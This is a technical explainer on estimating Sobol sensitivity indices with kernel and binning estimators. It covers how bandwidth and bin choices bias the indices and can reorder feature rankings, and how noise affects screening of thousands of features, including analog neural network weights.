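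For the index, h² has to balance 1/(nh), which requires a bandwidth of order n^(−1/3). Each bias is then of order n^(−2/3), smaller than the sampling error. Because the biases have opposite signs, one particular bandwidth makes them cancel:

h³ = (1 − S_i)·Var(Y)·R(K) / (n·μ₂·E[m_i′²])

This bandwidth is different for each input, and it depends on S_i, which is the unknown that the analyst wants to estimate.

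Suppose, for example, that the main effect is one full cosine wave, which is flat at both ends, and that its true index is 0.4. The table shows the results of the formulas for this case with the Epanechnikov kernel.

| Sample size | Bandwidth | Smoothing bias | Noise bias | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.108 (best for the curve) | −0.0366 | +0.0033 | −0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 (best for the index) | −0.0074 | +0.0074 | 0 |
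| 100,000 | 0.043 (best for the curve) | −0.0058 | +0.0001 | −0.0057 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 (best for the index) | −0.0003 | +0.0003 | 0 |

If the scatter is normally distributed, da Veiga and colleagues' formula for the smallest achievable variance implies a standard error of about 0.022 with 1,000 runs and 0.0022 with 100,000. At the curve's best bandwidth, the bias is 1.5 times the standard error with 1,000 runs and 2.6 times with 100,000. A confidence interval that ignores the bias is therefore less likely to contain the true value with more data, because it narrows around a value that is too low.

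Huang and Chen (2008), in *Analysis of variance, coefficient of determination and F-test for local polynomial regression*, reached the same conclusion for curves fitted with local straight lines. The best bandwidth for the curve is of order n^(−1/5), but splitting the variance with an error of order n^(−1/2) requires a bandwidth that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

Using another standard rule to choose the bandwidth doesn't solve the problem. *nprobust* (2019), a software package for kernel regression, avoids cross-validation because it can be numerically unstable and converge slowly. Instead, its rules estimate the best bandwidth directly, either at one point or for the whole curve. But these rules are all designed to make the curve accurate, and their bandwidths differ from the cross-validated one only by a constant factor, shrinking at the same rate as the sample grows.

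Cross-validation works better for an input whose main effect is flat, because a wide bandwidth does no harm there. Solís found that the bandwidth chosen for such inputs sometimes grew without limit, which leaves a flat curve and an index near zero. The underestimate mainly affects inputs with pronounced main effects, and Solís measured it for the strongest input at all three sample sizes. Solís proposes using a bootstrap, which resamples the data and selects narrower bandwidths.

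### What happens at the edges

Near x = 0, a window has no data on its left side. If the main effect slopes upwards, the neighbours on the right have higher values, so the fitted curve starts too high. At the other end, it finishes too low. Both errors pull the curve towards its mean and reduce the estimated index.

The error at an edge is of order h, larger than the h² error in the middle. The edge error affects only a strip of width h at each end, so its contribution to the index is also of order h².

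When a main effect is a straight line, all the smoothing bias comes from the edges, because a symmetric average in the middle of the range returns the line itself. In the running example, Y = X1 + 1.2·X2·X3, if X1 is uniformly distributed and the bandwidth h is a tenth of its range, the edge errors of the Epanechnikov kernel produce a smoothing bias of −0.013 in the index of X1. The earlier formula, which ignored the edges, gives −0.010, about a quarter too small in magnitude.

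Edges also affect the bandwidth that cross-validation chooses. The squared error near an edge is of order h², and over a strip of width h it adds a term of order h³ to the average squared error of the curve. For small h, this is larger than the order h⁴ term from the middle. The best bandwidth for the curve is then of order n^(−1/4), and the smoothing bias is of order n^(−1/2), the same as the sampling error. The bias therefore no longer outgrows the sampling error, but more data won't make it negligible in comparison. The best bandwidth is still of order n^(−1/5) if the main effect is flat at the ends, or if the analyst gives the edges no weight in the cross-validation score.

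Fitting a straight line in each window, as Da Veiga and colleagues did in 2008, removes the edge error of order h, because the line can follow the slope even when all the data lie on one side. Huang and Chen also count the variance along each fitted line as explained, which restores the variance inside the windows that ordinary averaging loses. By their formula, the part of the bias proportional to h² is zero for a uniformly distributed input, however steep its main effect. Another option, in the 2023 paper by da Veiga and colleagues, is a mirrored kernel, whose window always points towards the inside of the range.

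### Higher-order kernels

The smoothing bias is proportional to μ₂, so a kernel with μ₂ = 0 removes its largest part. No kernel with only positive weights has this property, because u² is never negative. The fourth-order Epanechnikov kernel achieves it with negative weights in the outer part of the window:

K(u) = (45/32)·(1 − (7/3)u²)·(1 − u²)

The kernel weights are negative where |u| exceeds about 0.65. At a peak of the main effect, an ordinary average is too low because the neighbours are lower than the peak. Negative weights on the outermost neighbours, which are the lowest, raise the average again. The remaining smoothing bias is of order h⁴ if the main effect has four derivatives.

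With the cosine wave, 1,000 runs and h = 0.108, the fourth-order kernel reduces the smoothing bias in the middle of the range from −0.037 to about −0.0003. But it also raises R(K) from 0.6 to 1.25, which roughly doubles the noise bias from 0.003 to 0.007. The total error therefore changes from an underestimate to a small overestimate.

A higher-order kernel does not by itself repair the edges. The cancellation needs the whole window, and an edge cuts part of it off.

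Cross-validation remains unsuitable for choosing the index's bandwidth even with a higher-order kernel. With a fourth-order kernel, the curve's squared smoothing error is of order h⁸, so cross-validation chooses a wider bandwidth, of order n^(−1/9). The index's smoothing bias is then of order n^(−4/9), which still shrinks slightly more slowly than n^(−1/2). For a kernel of order r, the bias is of order n^(−r/(2r + 1)), where r/(2r + 1) approaches one half as r grows but never reaches it. The fourth-order kernel has a clear advantage only if the bandwidth is narrower than cross-validation would choose for it. At a bandwidth of order n^(−1/5), for example, its smoothing bias is of order n^(−4/5).

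### How smooth the main effect has to be

Da Veiga and Gamboa (2012) state in *Efficient Estimation of Sensitivity Indices* that the estimator that plugs a fitted curve into the formula for the index converges only at a nonparametric rate, slower than n^(−1/2). Loubes, Marteau and Solís (2013) proved in *Rates of convergence in conditional covariance matrix with nonparametric entries estimation* that a plug-in kernel estimator can reach n^(−1/2). (They studied the variance of E[X|Y], but swapping X and Y gives the numerator of the Sobol index.) The results are compatible because they involve different bandwidths. A bandwidth chosen to estimate the curve well gives the slower rate, and a narrower one can give n^(−1/2) if the main effect is smooth enough.

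The table lists conditions that guarantee the n^(−1/2) rate for a first-order index. Smoothness is roughly the number of derivatives, and it applies to both the input's density and the main effect.

| Result | Smoothness | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chen, local straight lines | Two derivatives | Between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4) |
| Loubes and colleagues, plug-in kernel estimator | β of at least 2 | Between n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/(2β)) |
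| da Veiga and colleagues (2023), kernel estimator without self-products | α above 1/2 | Between n^(−1) and n^(−1/(2α)) |

Loubes and colleagues bound the bias by C₁·h^β + C₂/(nh), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With β = 2, this has the same form as the two errors derived above. However, the index-balancing bandwidth, n^(−1/3), is below the minimum bandwidth in their theorem. That minimum comes from a bound on the estimator's variance, which may be stricter than necessary, so the theorem doesn't show that n^(−1/3) fails.

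Their proof also shows where the noise bias comes from. Squaring the fitted curve multiplies every output in a window by every other output and by itself. The scatter in two different outputs is independent, so its products average out to zero, but the square of an output's own scatter is always positive. In 2023, da Veiga and colleagues left out the products of each output with itself. Their estimator has no noise bias of order 1/(nh), so it needs less smoothness.

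However, it needs the density of the input. An analyst who draws the inputs knows this density, but someone with a stored log usually has to estimate it, and the theorem then requires a very accurate estimate. If the density has two derivatives and the bandwidth is of order n^(−1/3), the number of additional input values must grow faster than n^(5/3). For n = 1,000 runs, that is on the order of 100,000 additional values, although their outputs aren't needed.

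Da Veiga and Gamboa reach the n^(−1/2) rate in another way. They estimate the joint density of input and output from a small part of the data, compute the index from it, and use the rest of the data to correct the index with a second-order Taylor expansion. The correction removes the plug-in bias, and the estimator attains the smallest possible variance in large samples. The 2023 paper, which Gamboa also co-wrote, describes the estimator as tricky to compute.

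When the main effect is not smooth enough, more data reduces the error more slowly. With β = 1, which allows kinks, the error bound in Loubes and colleagues is of order n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, which is as slow as nested simulation. Kinks at a few known places are less serious, since the 2023 theory also covers functions made of finitely many smooth pieces if the mirrored kernel treats each boundary as an edge. A jump is worse than a kink because every window that straddles it mixes two different levels. If a credit model's score jumps at an income threshold, for example, the smoothing bias of the index is of order h instead of h².

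Estimating total indices requires a much smoother function, because the kernel estimate has to smooth over all the other inputs. For a joint index of d inputs, da Veiga and colleagues require the smoothness α to be above d/2. With ten inputs, a total index involves smoothing over the other nine, so d is 9 and the function needs more than 4.5 derivatives. Nearest-neighbour estimators, which average over the closest data points instead of a fixed window, reach the n^(−1/2) rate only for groups of up to three inputs.

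## Does the bandwidth bias change which features appear dominant?

Bandwidth bias can change which features appear dominant, but the published tests with known answers don't show it changing the order of the top features. In the simulation where Solís measured the bias of cross-validated bandwidths, the two strongest inputs kept their order while two weaker ones became indistinguishable. That simulation was an easy case because all its inputs have main effects of the same shape, and smoothing is mainly a risk to rankings when the shapes differ.

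### A simulation with eight inputs

The eight-input product function that Solís used is called g-Sobol:

Y = Π (|4X_i − 2| + a_i) / (1 + a_i)

The inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a larger a_i makes input i less important. Solís set a_i to 0, 1, 4.5 and 9 for the first four inputs and to 99 for the other four, whose true indices are only 0.0001. Solís used cross-validation to choose a separate bandwidth for each input in each sample, with 100 samples at each sample size.

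The average estimates below are the true indices plus the published biases for the ordinary (second-order) Epanechnikov kernel. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the 100 samples.

| Input | True index | 100 runs | 200 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.716 | 0.646 (0.069) | 0.658 (0.044) | 0.669 (0.035) |
| X2 | 0.179 | 0.155 (0.082) | 0.162 (0.052) | 0.166 (0.046) |
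| X3 | 0.024 | 0.026 (0.041) | 0.022 (0.030) | 0.021 (0.020) |
| X4 | 0.007 | 0.025 (0.042) | 0.011 (0.017) | 0.009 (0.014) |

X1 has the largest bias, −0.070 at 100 runs, but its lead over X2 is so large that the bias hardly affects their ranking. The average gap shrinks from 0.537 to 0.492, which is still more than four times its standard deviation (about 0.11 if the two estimates are independent).

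X3 has a true index more than three times that of X4, yet at 100 runs their average estimates differ by less than 0.001. Smoothing lowers the estimate for X3 about as much as noise raises it. X4's true index is so small that smoothing can barely lower the estimate, so the noise bias more than triples it. Noise probably adds about as much to the estimates for the four inputs with a true index of 0.0001, which would put them close to 0.02. In a single sample of 100 runs, which of these six inputs ranks third is therefore close to random.

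Most of that confusion comes from scatter rather than bias. If the estimates were normally distributed and independent, X4 would rank above X3 in about 49% of samples of 100 runs. Removing the bias alone would lower this only to about 39%. By 300 runs the average estimates have separated again, but by the same rough calculation X4 would still rank above X3 in nearly a third of samples.

The fourth-order kernel roughly halves the bias of X1 at 100 runs, to −0.036. It does little for the weak inputs, which average 0.034 and 0.025.

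### The condition for a reversal

Suppose input a has a larger true index than input b. Their expected estimates come out in the wrong order if b's bias exceeds a's by more than the true gap:

bias_b − bias_a > S_a − S_b

With the same bandwidth h for both inputs, the approximate bias formula from the previous section gives

expected gap ≈ (S_a − S_b)·(1 − R(K)/(nh)) − h²·μ₂·(G_a − G_b)

where G_i = E[m_i′²]/Var(Y) measures how steep the main effect of input i is on average.

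The noise bias in the first term shrinks the gap but can't change its sign as long as nh is larger than R(K), just as in nested simulation. Only the second term can reverse the order, and only if the truly dominant input also has the steeper main effect. If the weaker input has the steeper main effect, smoothing widens the gap.

In g-Sobol, every main effect is the same V-shaped curve, |4x − 2|, scaled to a different height. G_i is therefore proportional to S_i, and a shared bandwidth reduces every index by the same percentage. Smoothing can't change the order of any two inputs unless it flattens the curves completely, so Solís's results are good evidence about the size of the bias but weak evidence that it leaves rankings unchanged.

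### Two waves

The following hypothetical example is built to show the top two inputs switching ranks. Inputs a and b have wave-shaped main effects, with true indices of 0.35 and 0.30. The effect of a completes three cycles over its input range, while the effect of b completes one. The remaining 35% of the variance comes from other sources.

Averaging with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel of standard deviation h leaves a wave with the same number of cycles, k, but multiplies its height by exp(−(2πkh)²/2). The index depends on the squared height, so smoothing multiplies it by exp(−(2πkh)²). Ignoring noise and the edges of the range, the results are:

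| Bandwidth h, as a share of the range | Input a (three cycles) | Input b (one cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true indices) | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.299 |
| 0.022 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| 0.05 | 0.144 | 0.272 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.202 |

The ranking reverses just above h = 0.022, close to the 0.021 given by the approximate condition. At h = 0.05, which doesn't look wide, the truly dominant input appears about half as important as the competing input. At h = 0.10, its apparent importance is almost zero. More data wouldn't help at a fixed bandwidth, because the values in the table already assume unlimited data.

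Castellan, Cousien and Tran (2016), in *Non-parametric adaptive estimation of order 1 Sobol indices in stochastic models*, measured the same effect. They started from the Ishigami function, another standard test:

Y = sin(X1) + 7·sin²(X2) + 0.1·X3⁴·sin(X1)

All three inputs range from −π to π, and the first-order indices of X1 and X2 are 0.314 and 0.442. Castellan and colleagues then replaced X1 by 11·X1, which makes the function oscillate 11 times faster in X1 but leaves the true indices unchanged. They estimated the indices for both versions using 10,000 runs, 1,000 repetitions and a kernel bandwidth of 0.1 for every input.

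In the original function, both biases were about 0.002 or smaller. In the modified one, the bias of X1 was −0.064 and that of X2 was −0.001. With several times as many runs, the bias of X1 was still −0.065. Assuming an Epanechnikov kernel, the theory of the previous section predicts −0.066 and −0.001 for the 10,000-run case, which fits this experiment well. The estimates for X1 also varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.01, far smaller than the bias.

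The ranking did not change because the affected input already ranked second. An input with the same fast wave and a true index of 0.50 would have had an estimated index of about 0.39, below X2's 0.44.

### When the top place is safe

Castellan and colleagues also applied the kernel estimator to a model of hepatitis C among people who inject drugs in the Paris area. The estimated index was 0.59 for the infection rate per infected injecting partner and 0.31 for the rate at which liver disease progresses from its early stages. Smoothing can't have reversed the order of these two inputs. It only lowers indices, so if noise bias and scatter are small, as they should be with 10,000 simulations, the true index of the infection rate is at least about 0.59. First-order indices of independent inputs add up to at most 1, so no other input can have an index above about 0.41.

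The same argument applies to any feature whose estimate is clearly above 0.5, including X1 in Solís's simulation. It does not apply when several features have similar, moderate indices. In an epidemic model with two uncertain rates, the kernel estimates were 0.38 for infection and 0.42 for recovery. A wavelet estimator, which adjusts its resolution to the data, gave 0.40 and 0.42. Castellan and colleagues attribute the lower kernel estimate for infection to smoothing. The smoothing again affected the second-ranked input, so the order did not change, but an equal reduction in the recovery estimate instead would have produced a near tie.

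### A separate bandwidth for each input

The bandwidth can differ between inputs. Cross-validation is normally run on each input separately and gives a narrower window for a curve that bends more. In the two-wave example with 1,000 runs, the bandwidths that give the most accurate curves are 0.021 for the fast wave and 0.053 for the slow one. With these bandwidths, the expected indices, including noise bias, are about 0.31 for the fast wave and 0.27 for the slow one, which is the correct order.

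Choosing a separate bandwidth for each input considerably reduces the effect of bias on the ranking. At a small bandwidth shared by all inputs, a wave with three times as many cycles loses nine times as large a share of its index. When each input has the bandwidth that best estimates its curve, h shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−4/5), where k is the number of cycles. The lost share then grows only as k^(2/5), so three times as many cycles raises it by a factor of about 1.6. At 1,000 runs, bias alone would reverse the two waves only if the faster one led by less than about 0.012. Each estimate has a scatter of roughly 0.02, so a pair that close would often swap places even without bias.

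At 100 runs, Solís's median cross-validated bandwidth was 0.051 for X1, 0.096 for X2, 0.187 for X3 and 0.373 for X4. The main effects have the same shape, but a weaker one is harder to distinguish from the scatter, so cross-validation averages over more points. As a result, X1 lost about 10% of its index and X2 about 14%. The stronger input loses the smaller share, which favours the correct ranking.

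But separate bandwidths also remove the guarantee about noise. With 100 runs and the Epanechnikov kernel, an input with no effect has an expected index of about 0.12 if its bandwidth is 0.05, but only 0.02 if its bandwidth is 0.3. The irrelevant input with the narrow window would therefore outrank a real one with a true index of 0.08 and the wide window. The full comparison has to include both errors for both inputs, and a reversal occurs if

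S_a − h_a²·μ₂·G_a + (1 − S_a)·R(K)/(n·h_a) < S_b − h_b²·μ₂·G_b + (1 − S_b)·R(K)/(n·h_b)

An analyst can't evaluate the inequality directly because the true indices and slopes are unknown. But it implies that a ranking of two features with similar indices is suspect when one curve is much steeper than the other, or one window much narrower.

### The flood model

Solís also tested the method on a model of a river and the dyke that holds it back, with 1,000 runs per sample. One output is the annual cost of the dyke in millions of euros. For comparison, *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) reports 12.5% for dyke height from direct simulation and 13.9% from a metamodel, a fast approximation fitted to only 100 runs of the model. The second figure is therefore not an independent measurement of the true value.

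Iooss and Lemaître held three unimportant inputs constant, while Solís varied all eight. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) lists large-sample values for the eight-input version, which are the better reference.

| Input | Direct simulation, five inputs | Large sample, eight inputs | Solís, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow rate | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.372 |
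| Downstream water level | 0.183 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| Riverbed friction (Strickler coefficient) | 0.159 | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| Dyke height | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.055 |
| Bank level | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

The five inputs are in the same order in every column, but these values are averages over 100 samples, and the second and third inputs are only about 0.01 apart in the eight-input reference. In the g-Sobol simulation, the estimate for an input of similar strength had a standard deviation of 0.046 at 300 runs, which suggests about 0.025 at 1,000. These two inputs therefore probably switched order fairly often in individual samples.

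Dyke height lost more than half its index, far more than smoothing can explain. Smoothing does flatten its main effect, which isn't monotone because a higher dyke reduces the expected costs of maintenance and flooding but costs more to build above 8 metres. However, X2 in g-Sobol also has a V-shaped effect, with an index of 0.179, and lost only 7% of it at 300 runs. A similar loss would leave dyke height at about 0.11. Solís's bootstrap correction, which selects narrower windows, raised the estimate for dyke height only to 0.057.

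The model's other output, the overflow in metres, gives another reason to look elsewhere. Solís ranks the inputs in the same order for it, with dyke height fourth. Iooss and Lemaître found dyke height a close second in a linear analysis, with 0.26 against 0.28 for the flow rate, and describe the Sobol indices as very similar. The formula for the overflow subtracts the dyke height and adds the downstream level. Dyke height varies uniformly between 7 and 9 metres, which gives it a variance of 0.33, while the downstream level has a variance of 0.17. (The downstream level also affects the river's depth, but too little to make up the difference.) Dyke height should therefore rank above the downstream level.

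At 1,000 runs, smoothing removes very little of a straight-line effect like this one. A difference in the simulated inputs or in the code more plausibly explains both discrepancies. The flood model therefore shows an apparent change of rank, but gives little evidence that bandwidth bias caused it.

### The same problem with bins

An estimator that cuts an input into bins has no bandwidth, but its bins do the same job. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* shows that the usual choice, bins with equal numbers of points, can leave a large bias even with 100,000 samples. The test function was

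Y = a·X1 + b·X2² + c·X1·X2 + 0·X3

with 50 bins per input. When the inputs were normally distributed, the index of X2 was clearly too low. The bins in the tails are wide, because few points fall there, and the tails are also where the square changes fastest. Bins of equal width reduced the bias because the badly approximated outer bins then contained few points and counted for little. When the inputs were uniformly distributed, the two kinds of bins coincided and gave similar accuracy.

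Binning lowers the estimated index by the average variance of the main effect within a bin, divided by the variance of the output. For a standard normal input cut into 50 equally filled bins, a squared effect loses about 7% of its index and a straight-line effect about 0.5%. A squared effect with a true index of 0.32 would therefore be estimated at 0.298, below the 0.308 estimated for a straight-line effect with a true index of 0.31. This reversal involves ordinary curves, unlike the example with the two waves, and more data would not undo it unless the analyst also changed the bins.

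### No direct test on neural networks

No study on arXiv appears to have tested whether the bandwidth changes a kernel-estimated Sobol ranking of a neural network's input features. Studies that compute Sobol indices for networks generally choose the inputs themselves and rerun the network, so they don't need a bandwidth. Miao and Matveev used Monte Carlo integration for their diabetes network. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) treats a single neuron's response as the output and changes several image properties at once, using quasi-random points and a standard pick-freeze design.

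The closest case is *Scalable extensions*, which applies its estimator to two problems in analog neural networks. These networks compute with physical quantities such as currents instead of digital numbers. The inputs in both problems are device parameters, not features such as pixels or a patient's age, and the estimator uses bins instead of kernels.

How reliably a kernel estimator ranks network features therefore depends on the shapes of their main effects, which can differ greatly within one model. A classifier may respond gradually to one feature and switch abruptly at a threshold in another. Suppose both features are uniformly distributed and the analyst uses an Epanechnikov kernel with a bandwidth of a tenth of the range. Ignoring noise, the estimated index is about 3% too low for a straight-line effect and about 10% too low for a single jump in the middle of the range. The threshold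 feature could have a true index up to 8% higher than the gradual one and still rank second, for example with true indices of 0.32 and 0.30.

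## What happens when there are thousands of features?

In a ranking of thousands of features, random error is usually a greater danger than smoothing. Smoothing can reverse the order of two features only if their main effects have different shapes, but random error can put an irrelevant feature near the top by chance if there are enough irrelevant features. Pick-freeze also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, estimated total indices for the 784 pixels of a small network that reads handwritten digits. At a million samples per pixel, that took about 785 million forward passes for a single input distribution.

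In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories developed the bin-based estimator for problems of this size. It estimates only first-order indices, because given-data estimates of total indices need far more samples.

### How the binning estimator works

The variance of Y is the variance of the main effect plus the average scatter of Y at a fixed X_i. The first-order index is therefore 1 minus the scatter's share of the variance, which the estimator approximates in four steps:

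1. Cut the range of input i into M bins.
2. Compute the sample variance s_k² of the outputs in each bin k.
3. Average these variances, weighting each by P_k, the share of the N samples that fall in the bin.
4. Divide by V̂, the sample variance of all the outputs, and subtract the result from 1:

estimate of S_i = 1 − Σ P_k·s_k² / V̂

The outputs in a bin vary partly because the other inputs vary, and partly because the main effect changes from one side of the bin to the other:

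Var(Y | bin k) = average scatter at a fixed X_i in bin k + Var(m_i | bin k)

The estimator counts both terms as scatter. The second one is therefore missing from the index, which explains the downward bias of wide bins.

Noise bias is a smaller problem. It raised the index of an irrelevant input from 0 to 0.1 in the earlier example with ten slices, but the sample variances in step 2 correct for the number of points in each bin. The weighted average and V̂ then both estimate Var(Y) for an irrelevant input, so its index averages about zero and is often negative.

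An appendix to the revised paper contains a sign error, which leads to a different conclusion, that the correction shifts such estimates upward. The factor (N − 1)P_k/(N·P_k − 1) equals 1 plus (1 − P_k)/(N·P_k − 1), but the appendix has a minus instead of the plus. With the right sign, the shift is downward and cancels the noise bias. In simulations by Portone and colleagues, the estimates for irrelevant inputs centre on zero, which is consistent with this.

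Without the correction, estimates tend to be too low with few bins and too high with many, as Zhang and Chen (2025) proved in *A Model-Free, Partition-Based Approach to Estimating Sobol’ Indices from Existing Datasets*. The best number of bins is larger for strong inputs than for weak ones. Even with the correction, extra bins make the estimates noisier, so *Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends a small number.

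### Why equal-width bins did better

X2 in the test function described earlier had a true index of 0.5 with normally distributed inputs. With 50 equal-probability bins, the 7% loss calculated for a squared effect would lower its estimates to about 0.47, which is consistent with the bias still visible at 100,000 samples.

More than nine-tenths of that loss comes from the two outermost bins, which together contain 4% of the samples. If 50 equal-width bins cover the range from −4 to 4 instead, the outermost bins contain far fewer samples, and the loss is about 0.4%.

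Doubling the number of equal-probability bins to 100 would only halve the loss, and it would make the estimate for an irrelevant input about 40% noisier.

Equal-width bins aren't always better. If the input is income, a few very rich people can stretch the range so far that nearly everyone else falls into the first bin, and the main effect inside that bin is lost.

### Noise across many near-zero indices

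The size of the noise follows from a standard result. For an input with no effect, the bin means differ only by chance. If the bins are well filled, N times the estimated index behaves like a chi-squared variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom (a sum of M − 1 squared standard normal numbers), minus its mean. Its standard deviation is √(2(M − 1)), so

standard error of a zero index ≈ √(2(M − 1)) / N

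This error shrinks as 1/N, much faster than the usual 1/√N, because the index squares the chance differences between bin means, which are of order 1/√N. Portone and colleagues observed the same rate in their simulations.

They also tested a g-Sobol function with 1,000 inputs. Its true indices are 0.061 for X1, 0.015 for X2, and less than 0.0001 for the weakest input. The true indices add up to 0.35, and interactions account for the rest of the variance. With 1,000 samples, the positive estimates added up to 4.37.

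Noise explains nearly all of the excess. With 50 bins, the standard error of a zero index is 0.0099, and each input adds an average of 0.0039 to the sum of positive estimates. A thousand irrelevant inputs would therefore produce a sum of about 3.9, even if no single estimate were far off. The negative estimates would offset the excess on average, but people using a ranking look only at the top of the list.

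Ranking many inputs by their estimates favors those whose estimates happen to be too high. The largest estimate among 1,000 irrelevant inputs would typically be about 0.039, which is four times the standard error and more than twice the true index of X2. X1 would probably still rank first, but second place would often go to one of the more than 950 inputs with a true index below 0.001, even though any one of them is very unlikely to outrank X2.

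With 10,000 samples, the largest chance estimate drops to about 0.004, below the true indices of roughly the nine strongest inputs.

Selecting a fixed number of top features doesn't solve this problem. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) discusses an Alzheimer's study that kept the 15 highest-scoring of 130 biomarkers, and points out that such a cutoff always selects some variables, even when none carries any information.

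### The screening rule

Portone and colleagues use the negative estimates to measure the noise. True indices are never negative, so an estimate below zero must be partly error. The positive estimates are less useful because they mix errors with real effects. The rule has three steps:

1. Take all the negative estimates and add a mirror image of each on the positive side.
2. Compute the standard deviation of this symmetric set.
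3. Discard every feature whose estimated index is less than four times that standard deviation.

This requires no extra model runs and no resampling, which matters when the data don't fit in memory. But it assumes that most features have indices near zero and that the noise is symmetric.

Vita, a similar method for random forests, mirrors the importance scores that are zero or negative. *The revival of the Gini importance?* describes how to turn the mirrored scores into p-values. Müller and colleagues note that Vita needs many uninformative variables and therefore suits only high-dimensional data. The standard importance scores of irrelevant variables are also skewed towards positive values, according to *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, so Vita has to train and score its forests on separate halves of the data.

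Portone and colleagues checked whether the noise is symmetric for Sobol indices by simulating an irrelevant input with outputs of increasing skewness. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and values above 1 are high. At a skewness of 6.3, the noise was approximately symmetric with 1,000 samples. At 63.2, it was clearly lopsided in small samples and became roughly symmetric only in larger ones.

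However, approximate symmetry isn't enough for a threshold four standard deviations from the centre, because a chi-squared variable with 49 degrees of freedom has a longer tail on the right than on the left. Mirroring the left side underestimates the standard deviation by about 8% and misses the longer right tail. The table uses the chi-squared formula to show how many irrelevant features would pass at different thresholds with 50 bins.

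| Threshold, in estimated standard deviations | Share passing if the noise were normal | Share passing, chi-squared noise | Out of 1,000 features | Out of 174,128 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 43 | about 7,500 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.75% | 7 or 8 | about 1,300 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1 | about 170 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 0.1 | about 18 |

A threshold of four is adequate for 1,000 features, but not for 174,128 if every false positive matters. A higher threshold discards more real effects. With 1,000 samples of the g-Sobol function, a threshold of four corresponds to an index of about 0.036, and only X1 has a true index above that.

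The rule also does not cover the order of the features that pass. Estimation errors are larger for large indices than for zero ones, and for large indices they shrink only as 1/√N. With 50,000 samples and 50 bins, a feature with a true index of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, ten times that of an irrelevant feature.

### Two analog neural networks

Portone and colleagues designed the method for analog chips, which save energy by storing each weight of a network as an electrical conductance. The chip can't set the conductances exactly, and setting them more precisely takes more energy, so an engineer wants to know which weights most need precision. The inputs in this analysis are the weights with their random errors, and a large index for a weight means that its errors cause much of the variation in the network's performance.

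They simulated two such networks. The first detects bright spots in small satellite images, and the second sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes.

| | Satellite network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Output | Average predicted brightness over 5,000 images | Share of 1,000 images classified correctly |
| Samples | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Screening threshold | 0.00065 | 0.0000484 |
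| Weights retained | 209 (2.0%) | 1,205 (0.7%) |
| Sum of their indices | 0.97 | 0.28 |

Both analyses used 50 equal-width bins. Equal-probability bins were impractical for the satellite network because the hardware sets small conductances to a minimum value. This makes many weights exactly zero in a large share of the samples, and identical values can't be split between bins.

For the CIFAR-10 network, 10,000 samples of all the weights take up about 13 gigabytes. Portone and colleagues therefore fix the bins using a first batch, then update the count, mean and variance in each bin with each later batch. This requires storing only about 26 million numbers for these running totals, however many samples there are.

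The chi-squared formula predicts a threshold of 0.0000486 for the CIFAR-10 network, almost exactly the actual threshold. This is good evidence that most of the estimates near zero are noise of the expected kind. It also suggests that around 170 of the 1,205 retained weights, or one in seven, passed the threshold by chance. For the satellite network, the formula predicts 0.00073, slightly above the actual threshold, perhaps because some bins were empty. By the same reasoning, between 10 and 25 of its 209 retained weights are probably false positives.

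The ten largest indices in the satellite network add up to 0.52, and eight of them belong to weights in the first layer, which has only 72 weights. Doubling the number of bins to 100 did not change which indices were largest.

Portone and colleagues think the total of 0.97 is probably too high, because it leaves almost no variance for interactions. But noise in the retained indices can explain only a few hundredths of that total. Small errors in the weights may have nearly additive effects, which would make a total close to 1 plausible. Portone and colleagues left it to future work to check how much of the variance these weights actually cause.

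In the CIFAR-10 network, the errors were large enough to reduce average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. Portone and colleagues expect interactions to explain much of the missing 72% of the variance, but tiny main effects could also add up to that much. Divided evenly among the 172,923 discarded weights, 72% is about 0.000004 each, less than a tenth of the threshold. Summing all the estimates, including the negative ones, would help distinguish the two explanations because most of the noise would cancel.

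### What carries over to pixels and tokens

The noise formula applies to any independent features, so chance overestimates distort a ranking of 10,000 pixels just as they distort a ranking of 10,000 weights. The rest of the method is harder to transfer.

Hardware errors were independent in the simulations, but neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, and this correlation can give a pixel a nonzero first-order index even if the model doesn't use it. Real photographs might therefore contain few pixels with a true index of zero, and so produce too few negative estimates for the screening rule to work.

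Hoyt and Owen avoided the correlations by drawing each pixel independently, but their results depended on the distribution they drew from. They estimated the sum of all 784 total indices, which cannot exceed 784. For the predicted probability of the digit 1, the estimate was 936 with random black and white pixels and 4,109 with random greys. The network's output hardly varied on these images, so dividing by its tiny variance magnified the errors. When they drew each pixel from its values in real digits, the sums for that output were between 2.9 and 8.4.

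Using the network's raw scores instead of probabilities reduced the sums of the total indices to between 1.35 and 1.92. Each sum counts every main effect once and every interaction at least twice, so main effects account for at least 2 minus the sum, as a share of the variance. This minimum ranges from 8% to 65% for the raw scores, so first-order screening can detect some of the effects on them. For the probabilities, most of the sums are above 2, which makes the bound uninformative. In one of the heatmaps for the digit 0, a bright spot left of the centre appears in the total indices but not in the first-order ones, so a binning estimator would miss it.

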